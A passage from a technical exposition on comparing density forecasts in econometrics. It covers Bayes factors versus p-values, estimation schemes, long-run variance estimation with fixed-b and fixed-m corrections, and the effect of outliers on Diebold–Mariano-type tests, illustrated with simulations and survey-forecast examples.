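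Many Bayesian studies plot the running total of score differences. *Minnesota BART* (2025) compares priors for a forecasting model built from regression trees by their cumulative log scores over the last 56 periods, separately for output and the federal funds rate. Hiraki and colleagues also plot running totals for each series. Such a plot shows when one model gained on another, which an average does not show. But the total is a Bayes factor for the whole model only if each density covers all the series that later forecasts use as data. A total for output alone leaves out the evidence in the other series. Data revisions also prevent the total from being a Bayes factor, because the outcome that a researcher scores then differs from the number that enters the next estimation sample.

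### Why 148 to 1 and p = 0.046 can both be right

The same 100 forecasts give strong odds and a borderline p-value because the two calculations compare the data with different hypotheses. The Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that the outcomes come from the first method's densities, f, with the hypothesis that they come from the second's, g. If they come from g, the expected value of f(y)/g(y) is 1, because f integrates to 1. So if the score difference d is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, its mean must be −0.25²/2, or about −0.031. If the outcomes come from f, the mean must be about +0.031.

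The sum of 100 uncorrelated differences has a standard deviation of 2.5. The observed sum of 5 therefore lies at these distances from what each hypothesis predicts:

| Hypothesis | Expected sum | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes come from the second method's densities | −3.1 | 3.25 |
| Equal expected scores | 0 | 2.00 |
| Outcomes come from the first method's densities | +3.1 | 0.75 |

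The Bayes factor is 148, the ratio of the normal curve's height at 0.75 to its height at 3.25. The p-value comes from the middle row, where neither method is correct and both are equally far from the truth. The Bayes factor gives that possibility no weight. If the hypothesis that the first method is right is compared directly with that possibility, the odds on the first method are only 5.6 to 1.

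The gap can be far wider when neither method is close to the truth. Suppose the two normal forecasts have mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2, and in 100 periods the outcome is 0 in 75 and 3 in the other 25, in no particular order. The wide forecast's total log score is higher by 15.1, which gives odds of about 3.5 million to 1. But the score differences have a standard deviation of 1.46, so the t-statistic is only 1.03 and the p-value is 0.30. If only 20 of the outcomes had been 3, the narrow forecast would have had the higher total. The count could easily be 20 in one sample and 25 in the next, so the data leave real doubt about which forecast would score better in the long run, even though the wide forecast is almost certainly the better description if one of the two must be true.

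Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, explicitly assume that their models are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Without this assumption, the ratio between two models still measures how much better one predicted the data, but a ratio of 148 to 1 does not imply a 99.3% probability that the first model is true.

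A forecaster who doubts that any of the models is true may do better to combine them. In the example, a forecast that gives each normal density a weight of one half has an average log score of −1.75, compared with −1.89 for the wide forecast and −2.04 for the narrow one. In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2009) also found that some models of stock returns with clearly inferior log scores still had positive weight in the best combination. Odds of millions to one against a model are therefore not enough reason to discard its forecasts.

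### Forecasts several periods ahead

The Bayesian reading of the sum holds only for one-step forecasts. Suppose two models both treat monthly changes in a variable as independent and normal with variance 1, but the mean is 0.1 in one model and 0 in the other. For the total change over four months, the score difference between the models is exactly the sum of the four monthly score differences. A researcher who makes a four-month forecast every month and adds up the score differences therefore counts almost every month four times. If the one-step forecasts give odds of 10 to 1, the four-month forecasts give apparent odds of about 10,000 to 1 from the same data.

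Pajor and colleagues write that the average or sum of log scores at longer horizons has "no direct Bayesian interpretation". For a single four-month-ahead forecast, the ratio of the two models' predictive densities at the outcome is a valid Bayes factor for someone who learns that outcome and nothing about the months between. But each new forecast uses more data, including some of those months, so the product of the ratios does not update any one person's beliefs.

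They propose splitting the evidence into two parts, one for how well the models forecast k periods ahead and one for how the odds change as new observations arrive. In their simulations, where they knew which model had generated the data, the odds that included the second part favoured the true model, but a less adequate model could come out ahead on k-step forecasts alone. When they compared models of unemployment, inflation and interest rates in the United States and Poland, the ranking depended on the forecast horizon and on whether they included the second part.

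## Is the statistic normal under fixed, rolling and expanding schemes?

A Bayes factor needs no limit theorem, but a p-value does, and whether the normal limit applies depends on how estimation error enters the score differences. The zero-versus-average example shows this for all three schemes. As before, outcomes have mean m and variance s², and the averaging forecaster centres the density on ȳ, the average of past outcomes. Let e = ȳ − m be the error in the estimated mean, and let ε be the new outcome's deviation from m. The score difference, averaging forecast minus zero forecast, splits into two parts:

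$$d = \frac{\bar y\,\varepsilon}{s^2} + \frac{m^2 - e^2}{2s^2}$$

The first part comes from the new outcome and has a mean of zero and no serial correlation. The second part is the gain from allowing for a nonzero mean, minus the loss from having to estimate it.

Most published results for this example use squared errors. If the forecasters know the variance, s², dividing a difference in squared errors by 2s² gives a difference in log scores and leaves the t-statistic unchanged.

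### Fixed scheme: one error in every forecast

Under the fixed scheme the forecaster estimates the mean once, so e is the same number in every score difference. The finite-sample null holds if m² = s²/R, because the expected value of e² is s²/R. But that expected value is an average over all the first samples that might have arisen, and the researcher has only one. Given that sample, the second part of d is a constant that is almost never zero.

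With R = 25, s = 1 and m = 0.2, the null is true and each score difference has a variance of 0.0808. Any two score differences have a covariance of 1/(2R²) = 0.0008, and so a correlation of only 0.01, however far apart they are. Averaging over more forecasts shrinks the first part of d towards zero but doesn't change the second. The standard deviation of the average score difference therefore levels off at 1/(R√2), or 0.028, while the standard error that the researcher calculates keeps shrinking towards zero. As a result, the t-statistic grows without limit even though the null is true.

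For a researcher who uses the ordinary variance, a little algebra gives the size of the problem:

$$|t| \approx \left|\,Z + \frac{\sqrt{P}\,(m-e)}{2s}\right|$$

Z is a standard normal variable independent of e. If m is positive and the null is true, the second term is normal with mean and standard deviation both equal to ½√(P/R), so the distortion in this example depends only on P/R. The next table compares the rejection rates implied by this formula with those in McCracken's 2019 simulations, which used 5,000 artificial samples per case and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

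| Forecasts (P) | R = 25, formula | R = 25, simulated | R = 175, formula | R = 175, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 15% | 6% | 9% |
| 75 | 22% | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| 125 | 31% | 33% | 9% | 11% |
| 175 | 37% | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 33% | 34% |

The simulated rates are a little higher in small samples, where the researcher also has to estimate the variance from few observations. With R = 25 and 10,000 forecasts, the formula gives a rejection rate of about 90%.

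Adding lags to the variance estimate does not help. Within a single sample, the shared term looks exactly like a nonzero mean, so the researcher removes it by subtracting the sample mean before calculating any autocovariance.

McCracken's *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (*Econometrica*, 2020) gives a counterexample of this kind. It refutes Giacomini and White's claims that the fixed scheme satisfies their mixing conditions and that their normal limit therefore covers it. McCracken suspects that they misread White and Domowitz's theorem about functions of mixing data, which requires the functions to depend on neighbouring outcomes. Under the fixed scheme, each score difference depends on only R + 1 outcomes, the first R and the latest one, but the gap between the first R and the latest grows with every forecast.

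The other claim, from Diebold (2015), is that the statistic must be normal in large samples as long as the score differences are covariance stationary. They are in this example, because their mean and variance are constant and the covariance between two of them is the same at every date. But differences far apart in time are not nearly independent, so the average need not converge to its expected value.

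The test is valid for a narrower question, whether the two densities are equally accurate given the first R outcomes. Once those outcomes are known, ȳ is a fixed number and neither density changes. If ȳ is 0.2, the averaging forecast gains 0.02 per period, so rejecting equal accuracy is correct. When McCracken simulated his fixed-scheme process under the conditional null of equal accuracy given the first sample, one-step rejection rates were between 5% and 7%. A forecaster who intends to keep using the same coefficients can therefore use the test. It cannot show whether estimating a mean from 25 observations is generally a good idea, because 1,000 forecasts from one estimate amount to a single trial of the method.

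### Rolling scheme: errors that eventually leave the window

Under the rolling scheme, e changes as the window moves. In the example, one-step score differences R or more periods apart are uncorrelated, so the average score difference converges to its expected value, and the normal limit applies if P is large relative to R.

McCracken ran the same simulations for rolling windows of 25, 75, 125 and 175 observations. For the longer horizons he made the outcomes serially correlated over h − 1 periods and set m² equal to the variance of the estimated mean, which keeps the null true. The table gives the range of rejection rates across the four windows for a nominal 5% test.

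| Forecasts (P) | 1 period ahead | 3 periods ahead | 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7–9% | 12–13% | 18–20% |
| 75 | 5–7% | 7–10% | 11–13% |
| 125 | 5–6% | 6–8% | 10–11% |
| 175 | 4–6% | 5–8% | 8–9% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 3–4% | 5–7% |

The test is close to its intended size at a horizon of one period, even with 75 forecasts. At a horizon of twelve periods with 25 forecasts, it rejects a true null about four times as often as intended, although the error shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

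The test usually had low power. McCracken made the null false by using a different window from the one that makes the two methods equally good. Rejection rates were mostly below 20%, except with 1,000 forecasts, where they ranged from 2% to 82%. In a few cases, the test rejected a false null less often than a true one.

In the example, if m = 0.2 and the forecaster uses 75 observations instead of 25, the averaging forecast gains 0.013 per period. The long-run standard deviation of the score differences is 0.21, so the expected t-statistic is only about 2 with 1,000 forecasts. McCracken's simulated rejection rate in this case was 41%. Power of 80% would take about 2,000 forecasts, or more than 160 years of monthly data. This gain comes entirely from how precisely the forecaster estimates a single mean. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that two closely related methods forecast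 equally well, though comparisons between very different models can be easier.

Clark and McCracken's results for nested models of US inflation fit the theory less well. They chose the coefficients so that the smaller and larger models were equally accurate on average, and used a one-sided 10% test that rejects only in favour of the larger model. With one extra predictor and a window of 50 observations, normal critical values gave a rejection rate of 17% for 5 forecasts but only 5% for 150. In theory, the rate should get closer to 10% as the number of forecasts, P, grows relative to the window, R. To check whether convergence was just very slow, they tried a window of 100 with 1,000 and then 2,000 forecasts, but the rates were still well below 10%, at 4.8% and 5.2%.

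Another possible reason is an error in the variance estimate. In the zero-versus-average example, the long-run variance is only about two thirds of the ordinary variance. If the researcher uses the ordinary variance with a window of 100, the statistic is still normal, but its standard deviation is about 0.82 instead of 1. A one-sided 10% test then rejects a true null 5.9% of the time, no matter how many forecasts there are. Such an error could therefore account for much of the gap that remained with 2,000 forecasts. It cannot explain all the simulation results, because two-sided tests had median rejection rates of 9% to 10%, which suggests that in moderate samples the distribution also lies somewhat to the left of the normal.

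The normal limit also depends on holding the window length, R, fixed while the number of forecasts, P, grows. Clark and McCracken instead let R grow in proportion to P, and for nested models with weak extra predictors they obtain a limit that is not normal, even under the rolling scheme. Both results are correct, but a real study has only one R and one P, which do not show which assumption to use. Clark's rolling-window comparisons of vector autoregressions, for example, had about 95 one-quarter forecasts, only 1.2 times the length of the window.

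### Expanding scheme: a null that cannot stay true

With an expanding sample, the expected value of e² at origin t is s²/t. The expected score difference is therefore

$$E[d_{t+1}] = \frac{m^2 - s^2/t}{2s^2}$$

It equals zero only when t = s²/m². With m = 0.2 and s = 1, the zero forecast is better before origin 25 and the averaging forecast is better after it. If m = 0, the zero forecast is better at every origin. In this example, then, the null hypothesis of the Amisano–Giacomini test, that the expected score difference is zero at every origin, is false whatever the value of m. Before asking whether the statistic is normal under the null, a researcher needs a null that can be true. (Zhu and Timmermann's expanding-sample example avoids this problem, but only with a specially designed forecast.)

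One candidate is the weaker hypothesis behind Clark and McCracken's finite-sample bootstrap, that the expected score differences average to zero over the evaluation period. In the example, this hypothesis holds when m² is 69% of the rolling-scheme value, s²/R, if P = R, and 46% if P = 3R.

This null changes as forecasts accumulate. With R = 25 and s = 1, the two methods are equally accurate on average over the first 25 forecasts if m = 0.167, and over the first 75 if m = 0.136. A researcher who waits for more data is testing a different hypothesis about the same two methods. Average past accuracy can also differ from current accuracy. If m = 0.12, the averaging forecast has an expected loss of 0.002 per period over those 75 forecasts, but an expected gain of 0.002 at origin 100. A forecaster choosing a method for the next period cares about the second number. Clark and McCracken mention the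 alternative of testing for equal accuracy at the end of the evaluation period, which in the example means m² = s²/T.

A null about averages also raises a problem unrelated to nesting. When the expected loss difference changes over time, the usual variance estimate subtracts one overall mean and so counts the changes as noise. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) study this case in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*. In the earlier example of a lead of 0.2 that reverses halfway through the sample, suppose the score differences also contain independent noise with standard deviation 0.25. A Newey–West estimate with four lags then roughly doubles the standard error, and the test almost never rejects. With R = 25, T = 100 and m = 0.136, the expected difference moves only from −0.011 to +0.004, which is too small relative to the noise to explain why the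 statistic is not normal in that case.

### Why a shrinking mean does not restore normality

As R and P grow in proportion, the average null stays true only if the true mean m shrinks like 1/√R, the same rate as estimation error. Under the null, the true mean and the error in estimating it therefore remain similar in size, however large the sample.

Let a = m√T/s, which measures the true mean against the precision of the full-sample estimate, and let ρ = R/T. With B again a Brownian motion, the one-step statistic converges to

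$$\frac{\int_\rho^1\left(a+\frac{B(r)}{r}\right)dB(r)+\frac12\int_\rho^1\left(a^2-\frac{B(r)^2}{r^2}\right)dr}{\sqrt{\int_\rho^1\left(a+\frac{B(r)}{r}\right)^2dr}}$$

Setting a = 0 gives the earlier limit for nested models whose extra parameter is zero. The term B(r)/r represents estimation error, and without it the statistic would be normal. With R = 25 and T = 100, the average null requires a = 1.36, while B(r)/r has a standard deviation of 2 at the first origin and 1 at the last. The estimation error is therefore about as large as a, and it does not average out over the evaluation period because successive estimates share most of their data. If a were 10, the normal part would dominate, but the null would be false because the averaging forecast would be clearly better.

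No theorem justifies normal critical values here, but Clark and McCracken found them fairly accurate in simulations. Their expanding samples began with 40 to 120 observations and produced 40 to 120 forecasts, using inflation models with one or three extra predictors. Under the average null, a one-sided test at the 10% level rejected in 4.7% to 8.6% of samples at a horizon of one quarter. At four quarters, it rejected in about 10% of samples or somewhat more. At one quarter, the normal approximation worked better for expanding samples than for rolling ones, contrary to what one would expect from Giacomini and White's theory.

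These results make the common practice of using the test with expanding samples easier to defend than it would be on theory alone. But they cover only squared errors, linear regressions and normally distributed shocks, so they don't show how the test behaves for log scores from models that also estimate a variance or the shape of the tails.

### Models that remain distinct

The zero-versus-average example is a hard case because its score differences shrink along with the estimation error. If two models still differ at their limiting parameters, the score differences still vary substantially, and estimation error matters much less.

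Suppose the score differences of two distinct models have a standard deviation of 0.25, and one parameter is estimated under the fixed scheme with R = P = 100. The shared estimation error still enters every difference, with a standard deviation of 0.007. It raises the standard deviation of the t-statistic from 1 to 1.04 and the rejection rate of a 5% test to 6%, compared with 11% in the nested example with P = R. If R and P grow together, the distortion disappears for distinct models but persists for nested ones. If only P grows, the statistic eventually diverges in both cases.

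For distinct models on an expanding sample, the average null and the population null also become almost the same hypothesis, because the total loss from estimation error grows only with the logarithm of T/R while the noise in the sum grows with √P. West's theorem then supports normal critical values for both, under the conditions given earlier. The choice of null can still matter in samples of ordinary length, as in the earlier example, where twenty extra coefficients shifted the t-statistic by 1.4. That shift reflects a real loss of accuracy, which a test of the forecasts as made should detect, but it is an error in a test of the population null.

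A test's rejection rates can be inaccurate even when its limit theorem is valid. In simulations by Corradi and colleagues, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test rejected a true null too often when the models were distinct.

Under the fixed scheme, when the population null holds for nested models (m = 0), estimation error always counts against the averaging forecast. When P = R, a one-sided 5% test in favour of the averaging forecast rejects only 2.5% of the time. Corradi and colleagues report an earlier result that the statistic with the ordinary variance is standard normal under the fixed scheme whether or not the models coincide, but in this example that is true only if P is small relative to R.

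The table below summarises the cases for log scores and maximum-likelihood estimates. "Conservative" means a one-sided test in favour of the larger model rejects a true null too rarely. The nested column applies when the extra parameters are zero under the population null, and small enough to balance estimation error under the other two nulls.

| Scheme | Null hypothesis | Normal critical values, distinct models | Normal critical values, nested models |
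|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Finite-sample | Nearly right if R is large, wrong if P grows while R does not | Wrong unless P is small relative to R |
| Fixed | Population | Justified if R is large | Conservative |
| Rolling | Finite-sample | Justified | Justified if P is large relative to R, often conservative in simulations |
| Rolling | Population | Justified if R is large | Conservative |
| Expanding | Equal on average over the evaluation period | Justified if R is large | Wrong in theory, mildly conservative in one-step simulations with squared errors |
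| Expanding | Population | Justified if R is large | Conservative |

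## Overlapping horizons and windows: measuring the variance

Even when the normal limit holds, the researcher has to estimate the long-run variance of the score differences, and a poor estimate can make the p-value badly wrong. Estimating this variance is hard because the score differences are usually correlated over time, partly due to the forecast horizon and the estimation window.

### Where the correlation comes from

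A forecast made h periods ahead shares h − 1 of those periods with the forecast made one period later. In the earlier example of two models for monthly changes, the score difference for a four-month forecast is the sum of four monthly differences. Neighbouring forecasts share three of the four months, so their score differences have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation is 0.5 at two months apart, 0.25 at three and zero from four onwards. The long-run variance is therefore

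$$\omega^2 = \gamma_0\,[1 + 2(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)] = 4\gamma_0$$

In the example of 100 uncorrelated score differences with t = 2.0 and a p-value of 0.046, this overlap would double the standard error. The t-statistic would fall to 1.0 and the p-value would rise to 0.32, the same as with 25 independent forecasts.

These correlations depend on how the two densities differ as well as on the horizon. If the densities differ in spread, the score difference depends on the square of the outcome. For normal outcomes centred on zero with the correlations above, the squares have correlations of 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06. The long-run variance is then 2.75 times the ordinary variance, which gives t = 1.21 and a p-value of 0.23.

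Rolling windows create correlation between score differences at lags of up to R − 1, even when the forecast horizon is one period. In the zero-versus-average example, neighbouring forecasts share most of their estimation error, which makes their score differences positively correlated. But each outcome also enters later windows. A surprise that favours the averaging forecast therefore pushes later averages further from the true mean, which creates negative correlation. The negative effect is larger in this example, so a researcher who ignores the correlation rejects too rarely.

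Forecasters who are slow to use new information add further correlation. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) compared forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast. For unemployment in the current quarter, from 2007 to 2016, neighbouring differences in squared error had a correlation of 0.67, mainly because the no-change forecast tended to miss in the same direction for several quarters. The usual formula for that horizon includes no autocovariances and gave a test statistic of 2.83. Including them reduced the statistic to 1.81.

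### How many lags?

Researchers often describe the Newey–West estimator by its bandwidth M, which is one more than the number of lags. The autocovariance at lag j gets the weight 1 − j/M, and autocovariances at lag M or beyond get zero weight. A common rule sets M to 4(P/100)^(2/9), rounded up, which gives 4 for 100 forecasts. In the four-month example, this includes all three nonzero autocovariances but weights them by only 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The estimate averages about 2.75 times the ordinary variance instead of 4 times, so a test at the 5% level would reject a true null about 10% of the time.

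A larger bandwidth reduces this bias. With M = 13, the estimate averages about 3.6 times the ordinary variance. But it includes nine autocovariances whose true value is zero, and each adds noise. With 100 forecasts, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 40% of the true long-run variance. When the estimate is far too low, the t-statistic is too large, so normal critical values again lead to too many rejections.

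Diebold and Mariano's original test gives full weight to the first h − 1 autocovariances and ignores the rest. This removes the bias if the correlation ends there, as it does for the errors of an ideal point forecast. However, the variance estimate can be negative, which leaves the t-statistic undefined. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated forecasts six periods ahead and found negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with 8. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but a two-sided test then rejects automatically. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse also note that the score differences are correlated beyond h − 1 lags when large and small forecast errors come in clusters.

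### The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a small-sample correction to Diebold and Mariano's test. The researcher multiplies the t-statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and takes the critical value from a Student-t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier offsets a bias that arises because the researcher measures the autocovariances around the sample mean instead of the true mean, which makes the variance estimate too low on average. At a horizon of one period, the correction just replaces P with P − 1 in the formula for the variance. With 100 forecasts made four periods ahead, the multiplier is 0.965. With 25 forecasts made twelve periods ahead, it is only 0.54.

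The correction is easy to apply, but it does not account for correlation beyond h − 1 lags. The Student-t distribution also understates the noise in the variance estimate, because its degrees of freedom are calculated as if the P score differences were independent.

### Critical values that allow for a noisy variance

Fixed-smoothing methods accept that the variance estimate is noisy and adjust the critical values to match. The usual theory assumes that the bandwidth becomes a negligible fraction of the sample as P grows, so that the estimate converges to the true variance. In 2005, Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang instead held the fraction b = M/P constant. The estimate then stays random however large the sample, and the t-statistic has a limiting distribution with heavier tails than the normal. For the Newey–West estimator, the critical value for a two-sided 5% test is approximately

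$$1.96 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3$$

With 100 forecasts and M = 13, this gives 2.35.

Coroneo and Iacone also consider a "fixed-m" method, which estimates the long-run variance from slow cycles in the score differences. Slow movements matter because fast ones largely cancel in an average. The researcher measures the strength of the cycles that complete 1, 2, …, m rounds over the sample and averages the results:

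$$\hat\omega^2 = \frac{1}{mP}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\left(\sum_t d_t\cos\frac{2\pi jt}{P}\right)^2+\left(\sum_t d_t\sin\frac{2\pi jt}{P}\right)^2\right]$$

Each cycle contributes two nearly independent pieces of information about the variance, so the t-statistic approximately follows a Student-t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. A smaller m keeps the test closer to its intended size but lowers its power. A larger M has the same two effects in the Newey–West version.

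Shin and Schor (2026) compared these methods in *ForeComp*, using McCracken's rolling-window design. The table shows how often each test rejected a true null at the 5% level with 75 forecasts, averaged over four window lengths.

| Variance estimate | Critical values | 1 period ahead | 3 periods ahead | 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h − 1 lags, full weight | Normal | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
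| h − 1 lags, full weight | Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Newey–West, M = 4 | Normal | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Newey–West, M = 12 | Normal | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Newey–West, M = 12 | Fixed-b | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

The last two rows use the same test statistic. The longer bandwidth kept the test close to its intended size only when Shin and Schor also changed the critical values. When they adjusted every test to reject a true null exactly 5% of the time, the long-bandwidth statistic had about as much power as the others, or more.

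A long bandwidth also captures the correlation that comes from rolling windows. With a window of 25 observations and 1,000 one-step forecasts, a 5% test that used the ordinary variance rejected a true null only 1.9% of the time. Including six lags raised this to 2.6%. The fixed-b test used 41 lags, enough to cover the whole window, and rejected 4.3% of the time. It was less accurate in a second design, where the next score difference was unpredictable, rejecting 6.8% of the time on average with 1,000 one-step forecasts.

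Coroneo and Iacone prove that their fixed-m test is valid under Giacomini and White's conditions. But fixed-smoothing methods do not make the average score difference itself normal, so they do not solve the problems that fixed and expanding samples cause for nested models.

### Professional forecasts of US inflation

Shin and Schor also replicated Coroneo and Iacone's comparisons, matching all 258 reported statistics to two decimal places. In one comparison, the result depends on the choice of method. It compares the median professional forecast of US inflation two quarters ahead with a forecast of no change, using 40 quarterly observations from 2007 to 2016. Positive statistics favour the professionals. The critical values below follow from the formulas above.

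| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | 10% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lags, normal | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| Fixed-b, M = 6 | 2.29 | 2.41 | 1.98 |
| Fixed-m, m = 3 | 1.91 | 2.45 | 1.94 |

The normal test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. The fixed-b test rejects only at the 10% level, even though its statistic is larger, and the fixed-m test does not reject even at 10%. With the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction, the normal test would not have rejected at the 5% level either. The survey's two-quarter forecast counts as three periods ahead (h = 3) because forecasters do not yet know the figure for the current quarter. At that horizon, the correction lowers the statistic from 2.10 to 1.97, just below the critical value of 2.02.

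The methods often agree. For inflation in the current quarter and the next one, all three tests reject at the 5% level over the same decade, but none rejects for forecasts three quarters ahead.

A fixed-b result can still depend on the bandwidth. For current-quarter output growth over the same period, the test rejects at the 5% level with M = 1, 2 or 3 but not with any larger bandwidth that Shin and Schor tried. For unemployment four quarters ahead from 1987 to 1996, it rejects with every bandwidth. Shin and Schor recommend plotting the result across bandwidths, which lets readers see whether a rejection depends on one choice of bandwidth.

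### From point forecasts to densities

The survey results concern point forecasts and squared errors. The problem also affects the Amisano–Giacomini test because the calculation is the same once the researcher has the score differences.

Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2022), in *Density forecast comparison in small samples*, checked this for forecasts that give probabilities for a set of ranges, using the quadratic and ranked probability scores instead of the log score. In one set of simulations with the quadratic score, each forecast error was the sum of four shocks, and neighbouring errors shared three of them. With 40 forecasts, a one-sided 5% test rejected a true null at these rates:

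| Bandwidth M | Normal critical values | Fixed-b critical values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.7% | 10.8% |
| 6 | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| 40 | 23.2% | 6.5% |

Fixed-b critical values helped at every bandwidth, but they could not make up for leaving out much of the correlation, as the first row shows.

Correlation this strong occurs in real density forecasts. Coroneo and colleagues compared the European Central Bank survey's one-year-ahead forecasts of euro-area unemployment with a normal distribution based on past data. The differences in ranked probability score had autocorrelations of 0.82, 0.60, 0.36 and 0.18 at lags of one to four quarters, slightly higher than in the four-month example. With the quadratic score, the first two were 0.54 and 0.33. Because the autocorrelations depend on the score, researchers should examine them for the score they use.

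Probability scores of this kind are bounded, so these simulations do not cover cases where a few extreme outcomes dominate the average log score. Fixed-smoothing critical values do not correct for the influence of such outcomes.

### When volatility changes

A change in economic volatility can change both which forecast is better and how much the log score differences vary. In the earlier comparison of normal forecasts with standard deviations 1 and 2, suppose the true standard deviation of outcomes falls from 2 to 1. The expected score difference then rises from −0.81 to +0.32, and the standard deviation of the score differences falls from 2.1 to 0.5.

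Fixed-b critical values are unreliable when the variance of the score differences changes over time, because the fixed-b distribution depends on the whole path of their running total. Coroneo and colleagues state that the variance of this total must grow in proportion to time, a condition that fails if most of the variation comes early in the sample. The normal test with a short bandwidth needs only the average variance over the sample, so it remains valid in very large samples.

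Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse (2021), in *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility*, found large changes of this kind in the US survey. When they compared current-quarter forecasts of output growth with a forecast of no change, the differences in squared error had a standard deviation of 28.7 in 1969–1984, 5.0 in 1985–2006 and 6.0 in 2007–2017. The first period contains about a third of the quarters but 93% of the variation around the period averages.

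Their remedy is a wild bootstrap. In the simplest case, with no parameters to estimate, the researcher multiplies each score difference by an independent random number with mean zero and variance one. This gives an artificial series with no true difference in accuracy but the same changes in volatility. Computing the fixed-b statistic on many such series gives its critical values. The multiplication removes the serial correlation, but this does not matter in large samples because the long-run variance scales the numerator and denominator of the statistic equally. A fuller version allows for estimation error under both rolling and expanding schemes when the models are not nested, but it requires knowing how the forecaster estimated the models.

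In this application, the bootstrap gave stronger evidence for the professional forecasters than the standard fixed-b critical values did. In one-sided tests of whether the survey predicted inflation one year ahead better than a Phillips curve, the bootstrap rejected equal accuracy at the 1% level for every bandwidth from a tenth of the sample upwards. The standard critical values rejected it only at the 10% level for shorter bandwidths in that range and did not reject it for longer ones.

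Coroneo and Iacone dealt with changing volatility by splitting their sample into decades. Demetrescu and colleagues object that researchers rarely know when volatility changed, or how often. Splitting also leaves fewer forecasts for each test, which makes the variance harder to estimate.

The expected score difference may also change. For tests of equal average accuracy, Harvey and colleagues subtract a local average from each difference before estimating the autocovariances, to keep that change out of the variance estimate.

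### What it costs to avoid overlap

A researcher can avoid overlapping horizons by keeping only every h-th forecast. With 100 four-month forecasts, this leaves 25. In the example where each score difference is the sum of four monthly ones, the standard error of the average hardly changes, because the 25 forecasts still cover almost every month once. The critical value rises slightly, to 2.06 with 24 degrees of freedom. The researcher must also choose one of four starting months, and each can give a different test result.

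Keeping only the 25 separate forecasts loses more information when the densities differ in spread and the score difference depends on the square of the outcome. The standard error then rises by about 21%. If the test had 80% power with all 100 forecasts, its power would fall to about 64%, and the higher critical value would reduce it further.

The subsample t-test that Zhu and Timmermann recommend keeps every forecast but averages them in non-overlapping blocks. Its power depends heavily on the number of blocks. In Shin and Schor's simulations with 1,000 one-step forecasts, after they adjusted for size, the test detected a difference in accuracy 19% of the time with two blocks, 57% with five and 71% with ten. The fixed-b test detected it 81% of the time. With 75 forecasts, none of the tests detected it more than 13% of the time.

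Even if a researcher drops enough forecasts that the remaining horizons don't overlap, their estimation windows still overlap. With a rolling window of 25 observations, requiring separate estimation data as well would leave only 4 of the 100 forecasts.

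## What a p-value from the test can support

Even when the variance and critical values are right, a p-value from the test cannot show that one method is better in general, that it will be better next year, or that the two are equally good.

### When a few outcomes decide the result

One outcome can outweigh many others. For an outcome of 5, a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a log score 8.7 lower than one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The narrower forecast gains at most 0.69 per period, so it takes at least 13 other periods to offset that loss.

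An outlier raises the standard error along with the average. If one score difference equals x and the other P − 1 are zero, the average is x/P and its standard error is |x|/P. The t-statistic is then 1 or −1 however large x is, and the p-value is 0.32. The earlier example had 100 forecasts and t = 2.0. If one of its differences had been 8.7 in favour of the leading method, the average lead would have almost tripled, but t would have fallen to 1.5 and the p-value would have risen from 0.046 to 0.13.

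*Two Faces of Financial Chaos* (2026) compares a model that allows for bursts with the same kind of model with normal shocks. Over 252 months, the model with bursts scored 22.4 higher in total, and 17.8 of that came from March 2020. With the ordinary variance, the t-statistic could be at most 1.26, which it would reach only if the other 251 differences were all equal. The sample contains only one such crisis, which is very little evidence about how the models would compare in the next one, so the large p-value does not show that allowing for bursts is useless.

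Rare outliers can also cause false rejections when a sample contains none. Suppose outcomes are standard normal except that 3.5% of the time the outcome is 5. The narrow and wide forecasts then have almost exactly equal expected scores. But 41% of samples of 25 outcomes contain no 5s. In those samples, the narrow forecast leads by about 0.32 per period, with a t-statistic of about 3, so the test usually rejects the null hypothesis even though it is true.

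A different test would not solve this problem. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a related result for interval forecasts, where the informative outcomes are those outside the interval. If a sample is likely to contain very few of them, every valid test has almost no power, and the Diebold–Mariano test's additional rejections are errors. A longer sample may not help either when score differences have infinite variance. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) finds that a 5% test can then reject a true null as often as 70% of the time. Its remedy is subsampling, which estimates the statistic's distribution by recomputing it on many shorter stretches of the data. For emerging-market exchange rates, simple rolling-window risk forecasts were significantly worse than GARCH forecasts under the standard test but not under the subsampling test.

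### One recession, two scoring rules

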